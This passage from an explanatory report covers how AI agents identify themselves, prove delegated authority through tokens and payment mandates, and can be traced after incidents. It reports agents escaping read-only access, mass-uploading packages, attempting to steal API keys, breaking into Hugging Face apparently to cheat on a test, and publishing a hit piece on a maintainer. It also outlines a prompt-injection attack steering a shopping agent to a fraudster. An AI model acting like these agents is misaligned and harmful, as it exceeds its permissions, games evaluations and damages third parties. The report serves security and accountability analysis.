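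Amazon complains that Meta gave it no notice and that Meta's AI agent, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying piece of text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also says that Muse, which it considers an undisclosed third party, can open customers' account pages and order histories and appears to capture and store their login details. It compares Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which normally have agreements with the restaurants and airlines they deal with.

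When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses stored passwords and payment details without seeing them, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. This statement was not a reply to Amazon's block, and it doesn't address the complaint about identification. Part of Amazon's complaint could also still hold, because the details are stored outside Amazon even if Muse can't see them.

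The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) traces the dispute to Muse's use of ordinary websites through a browser, which it does when a service has no API (an interface for software). Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway. It may have done so by Muse's IP addresses, since the agent runs on virtual machines in the cloud.

A signature would probably not have stopped Amazon from blocking Muse. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but it also wants to decide which ones to admit, and it has sued Perplexity, another maker of shopping agents, over the same issue. By November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports from people familiar with the talks that the main points were advertising and search results. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising,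 and an agent could bypass the ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Both companies declined to comment on the talks.

Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, has chosen differently, confirming that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, buys from other brands' websites. It identifies itself and lets brands opt out, a weaker condition than the advance agreement Amazon expects of Meta.

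### Gatekeepers and privacy

Critics can fairly object that signing gives power to whoever checks the signatures. According to Rijo, Cloudflare counts an agent as verified only after its operator registers a key directory with Cloudflare. An operator that loses good standing with Cloudflare loses it on a fifth of the web's domains, which Lee and Becker describe as a deterrent "with teeth". Meta can negotiate with Cloudflare, but a student who runs OpenClaw on a home computer cannot, and may not know why pages have stopped loading. Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

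Signing can also reveal people's habits, and small users are again worse off. Ana's agent uses the same signature as the agents of B's other customers, so a shop that receives it learns little about her. If she ran her own agent and signed with a key on her own domain, the signature would point to a single person. Two shops could then compare records and find that the same agent had visited both. A company that checks signatures for thousands of sites could do this using only its own records.

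The IETF's work answers part of the objection. The group's charter, approved in October 2025, sets milestones for technical specifications and a best-practice document, and the draft doesn't set up an authority that admits agents. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and E can check it without having registered the agent or asked a third party. The draft includes no way for sites to share opinions about an agent, and it gives them no grounds for treating unsigned requests worse. Signing is also voluntary, unlike registration required by a government.

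The objection, though, is mostly about what companies do with the protocol. The draft leaves every site free to turn away agents that don't sign, or those that Cloudflare has not verified. If enough sites did so, signing would no longer be voluntary in practice. Meunier and Major say plainly that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol, and they place anonymous authentication outside its scope.

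Lee and Becker mention that companies could explore private rate limiting, which would cap a visitor's requests without revealing who the visitor is. Anonymous credentials are one way to do this. B could give Ana's agent a hundred tokens a day, using a technique called a blind signature to sign each one without seeing its serial number. The agent would hand shop E one token with each request. E could confirm that B had signed the token and refuse any token it had already received. Even if E and B compared records, they could not work out from the token which customer had used it.

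Such tokens would let E keep out a flood of requests while learning almost nothing about the visitors. Somebody must still decide who gets tokens, and sites must decide whose tokens to accept, so a small operator could still be shut out, just as it could be if sites didn't accept its signature. E would also find it harder to trace a misbehaving agent. Ana would gain little privacy when ordering, since E needs her delivery address anyway. The privacy matters more while her agent is browsing for a wheel, when a shop has much less need to know who is looking.

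## How an agent proves whom it acts for

Web Bot Auth lets shop E confirm that company B vouches for a request, but not that Ana wants a wheel or that she set a limit of €120. The simplest way for Ana to pass on her authority is to give the agent her password.

### Passwords and shared keys

If B's agent logs in with Ana's password, E's records show only that Ana logged in. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the party that receives someone's rights becomes "indistinguishable" from that person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and E can see that it represents Ana.

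A password also gives the agent all of Ana's rights at E. The agent can read her order history, change her address and buy a €3,000 bicycle instead of a wheel. Ana can forbid these actions in her instructions, but E never sees the instructions and so can't enforce them. If she later denies placing an order, E can't tell from its records whether she or the agent placed it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, reports that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the user's own.

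API keys have a similar fault, since anyone who holds one can pose as the agent, as on Moltbook. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls permanent keys "an antipattern" for agents, partly because they are hard to replace. It adds that the language model must never have access to credentials, because prompt injection could make it reveal them. Muse follows this rule, if Meta's description is right, but its login still looks to a shop like an ordinary customer's.

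### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. If shop E supported OAuth, Ana could let B's agent order for her as follows:

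1. B's software sends Ana to E's authorisation server, the program that grants access to accounts at E.
2. Ana logs in there, so B never receives her password. A consent page names B and lists what it wants to do, such as place an order.
3. If Ana agrees, the server issues a token, a signed piece of data that states what its holder may do. The list of permitted actions is the token's scope. The token also has an expiry time.
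4. B's software attaches the token to the agent's requests.
5. E checks that the signature is valid, that the token is meant for E, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. If the scope covers only ordering, E refuses to show the agent Ana's order history.

OAuth was designed to let access continue while the user is away, which suits an agent that keeps working after Ana closes the app. For cases where the agent needs a permission she didn't grant at the start, South recommends an existing standard called CIBA. The server sends a request to Ana's phone, and the agent can do other work until she answers.

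Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Safer versions tie the token to a private key, and the recipient checks that the sender holds the key. FAPI, a set of OAuth rules for banking and other high-risk services, requires this protection, according to South.

OAuth helps only where the platform offers it. South notes that agents working through ordinary web pages, as Muse often does, bypass the controls built into software interfaces. Before Ana can delegate anything at E through OAuth, E has to build an interface for agents, and E can then decide which agents may use it.

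### Ana's purchase in token form

A purchase that passes through two agents needs more than one token. Assume that company F runs an authorisation server where Ana has an account, that B, D and E all accept F's tokens, and that D's agent pays the shop directly instead of returning a card number.

Ana asks for a wheel costing at most €120 and approves the request on F's consent page. F issues a shopping token to B's agent. The agent finds the wheel for €112 at shop E and sends the shopping token to D with a request to pay. D's agent can't use the shopping token at E, because that token names B's agent as the actor and D as the recipient. D therefore sends the shopping token and its own credential to F, which returns a payment token. Jones's standard, RFC 8693, defines this step, which is called OAuth token exchange.

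| Field and its standard name | Shopping token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Company F | Company F |
| Principal (sub) | Ana | Ana |
| Acting agent (act) | B's shopping agent | D's payment agent, with B's shopping agent nested inside |
| Recipient (aud) | Company D | Shop E |
| Permitted action (scope) | Pay for one bicycle wheel | Pay for order 5012, one bicycle wheel |
| Spending limit (no field in RFC 8693) | €120 | €112 |
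| Expiry (exp) | 18:00 | 10:35 |

RFC 8693 has no field for an amount, so the €120 limit is added here only as an illustration. All the companies would have to agree on what the limit means, such as whether it includes postage.

In the payment token, the fields for Ana and the two agents would look like this:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent.company-d.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "shopping-agent.company-b.example"
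  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent making the current request, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. If D's agent passed the job to another agent, F would add a new outer "act" containing these two.

D has to send its own credential along with the shopping token. With only the shopping token, F could issue a token for impersonation but not for delegation, and D's agent would look like Ana to shop E. The shopping token can also include a "may_act" field, which names D's agent as allowed to act for Ana. F can then refuse a stranger who has copied the token and tries to exchange it.

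The nested names are of limited use to E because the standard requires a recipient to base its decision on the main fields and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only. If E has blocked B's agent for placing five hundred mistaken orders, it is not supposed to reject D's agent merely because B's agent appears in the inner layer.

### Narrowing authority at each hop

The payment token stays within the shopping token's limits. It covers one order of at most €112 at one shop and expires after five minutes. Without this narrowing, B's agent could ask D to spend €500 and show a chain of names that leads back to Ana. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID login standard, would require the permissions granted at each step to stay within those of the previous step, and would require services to check the whole chain. RFC 8693 allows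 F to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to.

Narrowing each token doesn't limit total spending. B's agent could send the shopping token to D five times, and D could exchange it for five payment tokens of €112 each. Each is within the €120 limit, but together they let Ana's agents spend €560. Jones notes that an exchange leaves the original token valid unless its issuer made it for single use.

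Either F or D would therefore have to keep a running total. South suggests credentials that work only a fixed number of times, and a single-use credential would be enough for one wheel. IETF's *DAAP* (2026), a draft on delegation to agents, covers narrowing an agent's permissions through token exchange but leaves payments and budget records to other specifications.

Token exchange at least lets F keep count, because D has to contact F for every payment token, but this adds a delay at each hop. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. B's agent could add "shop E only, at most €112" to its token and pass it straight to D. South considers this better suited to decentralised networks of agents, but it makes withdrawing a permission harder, since the issuer may not know who holds the restricted copies. F would also no longer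 be able to keep a running total.

### Additions to plain OAuth

Plain OAuth identifies the software that asked for access, which B may use for all its customers. South and colleagues would add two tokens to the ordinary login token that represents Ana. An Agent-ID token would describe her particular agent, including its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token, signed by Ana, would state what the agent may do and until when. It would also refer to the login and Agent-ID tokens, for instance by including their digital fingerprints, so that a thief couldn't attach Ana's permission to a different agent.

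South and colleagues use an invented medical case to illustrate the value of describing the agent in its token. A doctor's agent can read text but can't process video. It logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as a doctor. The agent misses a specialist's video assessment and recommends a diagnosis from the written notes alone. If its token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

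The proposal would also use a language model to translate a person's wishes into rules that ordinary software can enforce, and the person would approve the rules. "At most €120" is easy to translate, but "good value" is not. The proposal recommends relying mainly on limits to which accounts, files and services an agent can reach, because a system can list these. Limits on the agent's tasks would be a supplement. The proposal leaves the reliability of the translation to future work, so this part remains a design.

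South's OpenID Foundation paper followed nine months later and mostly assesses how far existing standards go. It concludes that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agent and the tools, and the user is present. For other cases, South calls for tokens that name both the user and the agent, permissions that narrow each time they are passed on, and approvals by phone. South also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions. In a shared chat channel, such an agent might open a salary file for a manager and then use it to answer an intern's question.

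Several IETF drafts have since developed parts of this work. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) builds on the "act" field and identifies each agent by its name and the organisation or system whose naming scheme it uses, because B and D might both have an "agent-7". An extra field can mark the actor as an AI agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence of the user's consent, which serves a similar purpose to Ana's signed delegation token. Both drafts are individual proposals, and the April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November. But by September 2026 the IETF's WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which describes how to combine existing standards for agents and requires each agent to have its own identifier and credentials.

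### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse authority that it validly holds. In the confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them. Prompt injection makes it fairly easy to exploit an AI agent this way, because the agent has to read outsiders' text to do its job.

While B's agent compares wheels, it might open a review page with hidden text that recommends shop X. A fraudster runs X and advertises a €119 wheel that he will never send. The agent chooses that wheel and asks D to pay, and F issues a payment token for shop X. The signature is genuine, Ana authorised B's agent, and D's agent is a permitted successor. The order is for one bicycle wheel, costs less than €120 and arrives before the token expires. Every check succeeds, and Ana loses €119. The tokens record what the agent may do and for whom, but not whose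 words led it to choose shop X.

Keeping credentials away from the model doesn't prevent this either, because the fraudster doesn't need to learn the token. If the model returns "pay shop X" as its next step, B's software attaches the token automatically.

Ana could have named the shop, the exact wheel and the delivery address in advance. The hidden text would then have had little to influence, but she would have done most of the agent's work herself. Any useful agent makes some choices itself, and an attacker can try to influence them.

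Narrow permissions do limit the loss. As South and colleagues argue, a tricked model can do only as much harm as its permissions allow. If the agent had held Ana's password and her shop account had a stored card, the same hidden text might have cost her far more than €119. In September 2026, the payment company Paytm kept permissions narrow in a ChatGPT plugin for businesses. The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework* reports that the plugin can look up payments and refunds but can't start either.

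In practice, an agent's permissions can be broader than its task requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran on general software accounts with far more access than they needed. Reviewers later found permissions that nobody could justify. The company also tried to reduce prompt injection by giving the model only selected fields from each document, but text planted inside a field could still reach the model and change a decision. This is a single deployment described by people who worked on it, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

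### Signed mandates and one-time cards

Payment companies have gone furthest in giving other companies a way to check a person's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user asked for. South describes two kinds. Ana's request for a wheel at no more than €120 would become an Intent Mandate. Once the agent found the €112 wheel, Ana would approve that purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If she had authorised the purchase in advance, the agent could create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase met the Intent Mandate's conditions exactly.

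Mandates would help if the agent spent €180 despite Ana's limit. If B had to forward the Intent Mandate with its payment request, D could compare the two amounts and refuse. If D paid anyway, Ana could use the signed mandate as evidence of her limit, although the law decides whether she must still pay the shop. Mandates would help less against shop X. Ana might notice an unfamiliar shop when she approves the Cart Mandate, but if she has authorised the purchase in advance, a wheel for €119 meets her conditions and the agent can buy it without anyone looking at the cart.

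A one-time card number, like the one D created in the first version of Ana's purchase, is another way to enforce the limit, and the shop needs no new software to accept it. But it contains no evidence of what Ana wanted, and it can just as easily pay for the wrong wheel. There is a good case for using both a card and a mandate, because the card caps her loss and the mandate helps to settle who caused it.

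Neither method fully works at a shop where Ana has no account. South describes a protocol called KYAPay that puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so an agent could sign up with a new service and pay it in one step.

The card networks have their own schemes. *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (Kawale, 2026) lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework among the standards in development. According to The New Indian Express, the two companies and Ant International have also begun work on a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework, meant to help payment networks, digital wallets, AI platforms and marketplaces verify the same agents. A shared check could keep out unknown agents, but it wouldn't by itself show what Ana had permitted.

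### India's paused protocol

India has tried to build agent payments into a national system. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) handled more than 24.5 billion transactions in August 2026. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, designed a Unified Agentic Protocol to register agents, verify them and authorise their payments.

*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the protocol would build on two existing tools. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to a second user, who could be an AI agent. Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Banks currently limit this to about $105 for up to 90 days. Because all the payments come out of the same reserved sum, the bank in effect keeps the running total that a chain of tokens lacks.

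NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September. It told payment companies late on 9 September that the launch was on hold, according to people who spoke to Kawale. The protocol needs clearance from India's central bank, and NPCI first has to address concerns about user protection, liability when agents go wrong and standards for governing them. Kawale's sources expected this to take a few months.

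The policy analyst Sakhuja, in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, argues that a registry can show which agent acted but not who is responsible. Sakhuja wants the user's mandate to the agent to specify its purpose, the permitted shops or categories, a time limit, and caps on each payment and on the total. The user should be able to cancel the mandate everywhere from one place. Each payment should also leave a record of how the agent understood its instructions, because a bank statement can't show whether the agent was allowed to choose that shop.

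NPCI would find it hard to enforce the limit on what an agent may buy. *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (Kawale, 2026) reports, citing people involved, that NPCI would confirm that a payment request is genuine without seeing what the customer is buying. That protects privacy, but NPCI couldn't tell groceries from headphones if the same shop sold both, so the shop or the agent's operator would have to check.

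### Companies with no shared identity provider

Ana's two tokens worked because B, D and E all trusted company F. Inside a single business, the employer's identity provider, which manages staff logins, can serve the same role as F. On the open web, Ana may log in to B and D with different accounts, and E may not recognize either login service. If every agent operator needed its own agreement with every shop, a hundred operators and ten thousand shops would need a million agreements.

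An IETF draft, informally known as Cross-App Access, lets an application reach another company's service through an identity provider that the service already trusts for logins. This could work for an employee if a travel agency trusts their company's identity provider, but it doesn't help Ana at a shop that has no link with her login service.

A second IETF draft repeats the exchange at each border between organisations. B's server would issue a signed grant, D's server would check it and issue its own token, and D and E would then do the same. E would have to trust only D, but it would also depend on D for the account of what happened earlier. McGuinness warns that when a company reissues a token, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier agents named in it. If D's server changed Ana's limit from €120 to €1,200, E would have no way to notice.

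Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 sets no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain. In the stricter versions of their IETF draft, each agent signs its own step. Another IETF draft, a companion to McGuinness's, proposes signed receipts that show which issuer added each agent. With these receipts, E could detect some of the changes D might make to the history.

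E would still have to find out whose keys made the signatures and whether Ana had authorised B. A dishonest B could invent a customer and sign every later step correctly. Ana's own signature, on a delegation token or a mandate, would rule this out only if E could connect the signature to a real person through someone it trusted.

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard could verify a chain of delegations, and the US standards agency NIST had published only a concept paper on the subject. McGuinness leaves the decision on whether an agent may act for someone to agreements between companies or to a trust framework, a set of common rules that many organisations accept. India's registry would be one such framework, designed so that companies don't need separate agreements with each other.

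Payments are ahead partly because shops and banks already follow the card networks' rules, so shop E doesn't need to know Ana's bank. Agents that post on forums or submit code have no equivalent network. If Ana ran OpenClaw at home and signed her own delegation token, E could confirm that the signature matched the key but would have no independent evidence that the key was hers. E could still sell her the wheel because her card worked, but a forum would have no payment to rely on.

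## Tracing an agent's acts after the event

An agent that opens a fresh account, or logs in with a password it found somewhere, leaves the platform with no signature from its operator and no token from its principal. Anyone who wants to know what happened has to work backwards from its traces. This is attribution: finding out after the event which agent acted and who ran it. It takes three separate findings:

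1. An AI agent acted, rather than a person or an ordinary script.
2. The agent was a particular system, meaning a model and the software around it.
3. A particular person or company ran that system.

Suppose shop E finds five hundred orders for wheels that no customer admits to placing. The delivery notes are fluent and all slightly different, which suggests that a language model wrote them. The style might point to C's model, but thousands of companies may use that model, so E wouldn't know to call B.

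### The flood of packages on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry of packages of ready-made code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026, it received more than 2,000 packages from newly opened accounts. The registry stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. At the time this looked like spam, and a board member of Ruby Central, which runs the registry, described a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026). Security companies could not see its purpose, because the packages collected public documents from British local government websites.

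On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* with the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit. The report attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits RubyGems with the report. This makes the evidence look stronger than it was, because RubyGems could have checked its own server records, while Kitts and colleagues talked to RubyGems but based their analysis entirely on the public packages.

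The names were the most obvious clue. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai", but anyone could have typed those letters. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded a package called oaifetchgemugkejy on 7 July, two months before the report, so nobody made up that name after the accusation.

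The code also seemed to be machine-written. Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, rated the packages that Kitts and colleagues tested as 100% AI-generated. They treat this as evidence that agents were involved, but not that OpenAI was. Even the first conclusion is slightly too strong, since a person can ask a chatbot for code and upload it with a script. The number of packages proves only that the process was automated, and spammers have used automation for decades.

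The remaining evidence is a resemblance to agents on another site, where the traces were better.

### The agents on DseWiki

A week before the RubyGems report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described some 18,000 posts by agents on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used the posts to pass each other answers to timed research questions. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but had found a way to write to it.

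About half of them used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website*. Those names prove no more than the ones on RubyGems. But the wiki had also recorded network addresses, and Von Arx and colleagues could use three kinds:

- **Cloud addresses.** 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
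- **Fetch-tool addresses.** Within minutes of an edit, requests to read the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. There were 380,901 requests from that tool in June. This points to OpenAI's technology, though an outside customer could have been using it.
- **Office addresses.** From 21 June, visitors came from addresses registered to OpenAI itself, and browsed as people do. The agents almost stopped posting the next day.

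The main rival explanation was that an outside customer was running OpenAI's models on rented Azure machines. Von Arx and colleagues argue that few customers would pay for an operation with more than 3,700 agent names over six weeks, and that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of the agents' behaviour. They also treat the sudden stop as a sign that OpenAI was in charge, but OpenAI could have cut off a misbehaving customer just as quickly.

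OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). The newspaper also treats them as the same swarm that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Von Arx and colleagues believe the two groups were distinct, which is quite possible because one company can run many systems at once.

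Once the wiki agents were identified, the similarities between their activity and the RubyGems packages became stronger evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the packages sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a page-fetching service that those agents used heavily. But anyone can use that service, and the May packages mostly sought different files of a similar kind. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a post named after the report, finds this overlap in files and methods the most convincing of the clues. That seems right, but the overlap alone would have justified only a strong suspicion.

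OpenAI confirmed on the day of the report that the agents were its own. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). This is the best evidence available on who ran the agents, because OpenAI could check its own records and had no reason to admit to somebody else's attack. The statement is much weaker evidence of what they did, since it omits their attempt to steal users' API keys, which Kitts and colleagues found. RubyGems saw no evidence that the attempt worked, according to TechRadar, but that can't be ruled out entirely.

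### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system but did not identify the model or the operator.

It had good records, with more than 17,000 logged events. Its staff first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Within hours, they had a timeline and a list of the stolen credentials. They still could not tell whether the intruder used a commercial model or a downloaded one.

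OpenAI's staff read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. That date comes from OpenAI's technical report; *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by the company. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an account at another company where its agents had stored files, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

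So each company held part of the answer, and they discovered this during a call about something else. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the server's name before then. The second finding depended even more on OpenAI. Two models took part, and the one that did most of the work was an internal research model, so no outsider could have recognised its style. The motive was also partly guesswork for Hugging Face. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), explains the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test, "as far as we were able to infer".

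### Four months and one week

In a third case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The three cases compare as follows:

| Platform | Agents' acts | Link to OpenAI | Delay | What made the link |
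|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11–12 May | 11 September | Four months | Researchers compared public files, and OpenAI confirmed |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | One week | Two companies compared private records |
| Australian health portal | 18 June | 10 September | Twelve weeks | OpenAI reviewed its own records |

Hugging Face quickly learned who was behind the break-in, partly because it was serious enough that the company investigated and published at once, and partly by luck, because OpenAI was investigating damage to its own systems that same week. RubyGems seemed to have a spam problem, so its staff had little reason to look for an AI company behind it.

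In the Australian case, it took 54 days to find the act and another 30 to report it. For RubyGems, only OpenAI knows how the four months divide between finding and reporting. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the Nightingale Collective's understanding that OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison thinks either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its records after the later incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact the registry. A legal duty to report could shorten only the time between finding an act and reporting it.

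The first part can take a long time even for a company that keeps records. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that two "critical" ones had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. Anthropic's first review of its records missed a January incident, which it disclosed in September, according to The Indian Express.

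### An operator without a name

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the plotting software Matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

The evidence that an agent was involved was circumstantial. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the profile, a running joke among OpenClaw users. But a person could have added the emoji and asked a chatbot for an angry post. 404 Media, which calls the author an "alleged" AI agent, points out that many supposed agents on Moltbook were people pretending to be agents.

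The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his account. He said he had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, rotated between several AI models, and meant it as a "social experiment". He also said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

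If this is true, it shows that an agent acted and that the software was OpenClaw, but it doesn't show which model wrote the post or identify anyone. Because of the rotation, no single model company would have a full record. He could prove that he controlled the agent by posting a message from its account, but this would not reveal his name or confirm his claim that he hadn't ordered the post. That claim helps him most, and the evidence for it, his instructions to the agent, is on a machine he controls.

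### Framing a company

Anyone can put a company's name in a package. Suppose a rival wants to embarrass company B. He rents a cloud server, has a chatbot write five hundred packages with "companyb" in their names, and uploads them to a registry. The evidence from the real cases would give him varying amounts of trouble:

| Evidence against B | What the forger needs |
|---|---|
| B's name in a package, account or email address | A keyboard |
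| Machine-written code | Any chatbot |
| Addresses of the cloud company that B uses | An account with the same cloud company |
| Files and methods known from an earlier incident | Knowledge of that incident |
| Requests from B's page-fetching tool | A way to make the tool open the page, such as giving B's chatbot a link |
| Visits from B's offices | Access to B's office network, or a reason for B's staff to look |
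| Secrets stolen from the victim | The same secrets |
| B's own records of what its agents did | Access to B's systems |

The order of events can rule out some forgeries. A forger who uploaded packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May could not have copied the DseWiki agents, because those agents first posted on the wiki on 24 May. The dates are stronger evidence against forgery for the shared methods than for the 49 shared files. The May packages mostly sought other files, so the shared ones may come largely from a further 83 packages uploaded on 18 June. By then the wiki pages were public and a forger could have copied them, although hardly anyone was reading them.

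The matching credentials at Hugging Face would be much harder to fake. The company's disclosure had not listed them, and OpenAI produced them before learning that they had already been replaced. Possession alone doesn't prove who broke in, because stolen secrets can pass from one thief to another, but OpenAI's records of its own agents supplied the missing evidence.

B's admission would be convincing, since companies rarely confess to attacks they had nothing to do with, but a denial would be much weaker evidence. If OpenAI had denied the RubyGems attack, nobody could have refuted the denial from the public evidence, and the company could have pointed to the possibility of a forgery.

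Such forgeries probably now take less expertise and money. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says that sophisticated false flags used to require a lot of both, while AI can help an attacker imitate another's style, language or choice of servers. Investigators therefore have good reason to leave some cases open. The research lab Transluce found what seemed to be OpenAI's agents attempting a crude attack on a US Department of Education website. It also found odd activity on other government sites but did not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*.

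### Records that would shorten the search

The most valuable evidence in these cases was in the operator's own records, which the operator could in principle edit. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. Each entry gets a digital fingerprint computed from its own text and from the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*fingerprint n = H(entry n, fingerprint n − 1)*

H is the hash function that computes the fingerprint. Suppose entry 2 in B's log records that Ana's agent paid €180 for the wheel. If B later changes this to €112, the fingerprint of entry 2 no longer matches, and neither do those of the entries after it. B could recompute all of them, so it must also sign the latest fingerprint at regular intervals, such as every hour, and send it to an outside auditor. The auditor can't read anything about Ana from the fingerprint, but if B changes any entry the fingerprint covers,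 the log will no longer match the auditor's copy.

A log of this kind can still be incomplete, since B may not have recorded every act. The agent must also have no access to the log. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal package server, and an agent with such access might be able to alter any records kept there. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for that server by design, so no one could tell from the credential which agent had done what. Each log entry should identify the individual agent and include the model version, the time, the destination and a fingerprint of whatever the agent sent.

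Others besides B should keep records. E and C can log their own parts of a transaction, and the cloud company can record which customer rented which machine. Microsoft could presumably have identified the customer behind the DseWiki edits from the addresses and times alone.

Records also have to last long enough to be useful. If every company had deleted its logs after 30 days, the Hugging Face investigation would still have succeeded, but OpenAI would have had no records to confirm the RubyGems attack or discover the one in Australia. Some evidence has already been lost. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing OpenAI's agents from public data. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters. In an earlier,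 unrelated dispute over access to its systems, Ruby Central commissioned a security audit that was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

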